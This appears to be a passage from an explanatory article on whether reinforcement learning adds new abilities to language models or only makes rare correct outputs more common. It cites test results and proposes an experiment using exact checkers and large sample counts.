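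A model that fails at every attempt may still have some of the ability it needs. In another of Hou's tests, the model saw only the question, with no worked examples, and was right 0.23% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to 8.9% in one run and 1.3% in the other. Three worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy to 18.3%, so the 39-fold increase in the first run need not reflect a new ability. The model could already do some of the arithmetic and had mostly failed to start answering. With those examples, even the model trained on exact rewards was right on only 44.4% of single attempts, while the untrained model answered 77.2% of questions correctly at least once in 32 attempts.

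Lucky guesses can also inflate the original model's coverage, so a trained model that guesses less will appear to have lost an ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues read some of the original models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning among them, so luck can't explain all of the coverage.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts before training and half the time afterwards, training has only made a rare output common. But nobody would have drawn a million samples, and without an exact checker nobody could have picked out the right one. The model has therefore gained an ability as far as a user is concerned, even though training has not taken it beyond what the original generator could propose.

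The best evidence would come from tasks with exact checkers and answers too complex to guess, such as formal proofs, programs or long routes through the junction puzzles. Researchers would create the problems after the original model's training and set the hardest ones aside. They would first draw a million samples per problem from the original model, using several prompts, to rule out the kind of failure that worked examples can fix. They would then train the model only on the easier problems, without solutions from any stronger model.

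If the original model failed a hard problem in all of a million independent attempts, its success rate would be below about three in a million with 95% confidence. A trained model that solved the same problem 10% of the time would have improved more than 30,000-fold. Jumps like that on many of the hard problems would make it difficult to argue that training only reweights what the model already produces in practice. If the trained model succeeded only on problems the original had occasionally solved, that view would be right for the training method used.

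The original model should also be tested with a step-by-step search that uses the same checker and as much computation as the training did. If that search solved the same hard problems, the judge's feedback would have produced the new solutions, and training would only have reduced the computation needed to find them.
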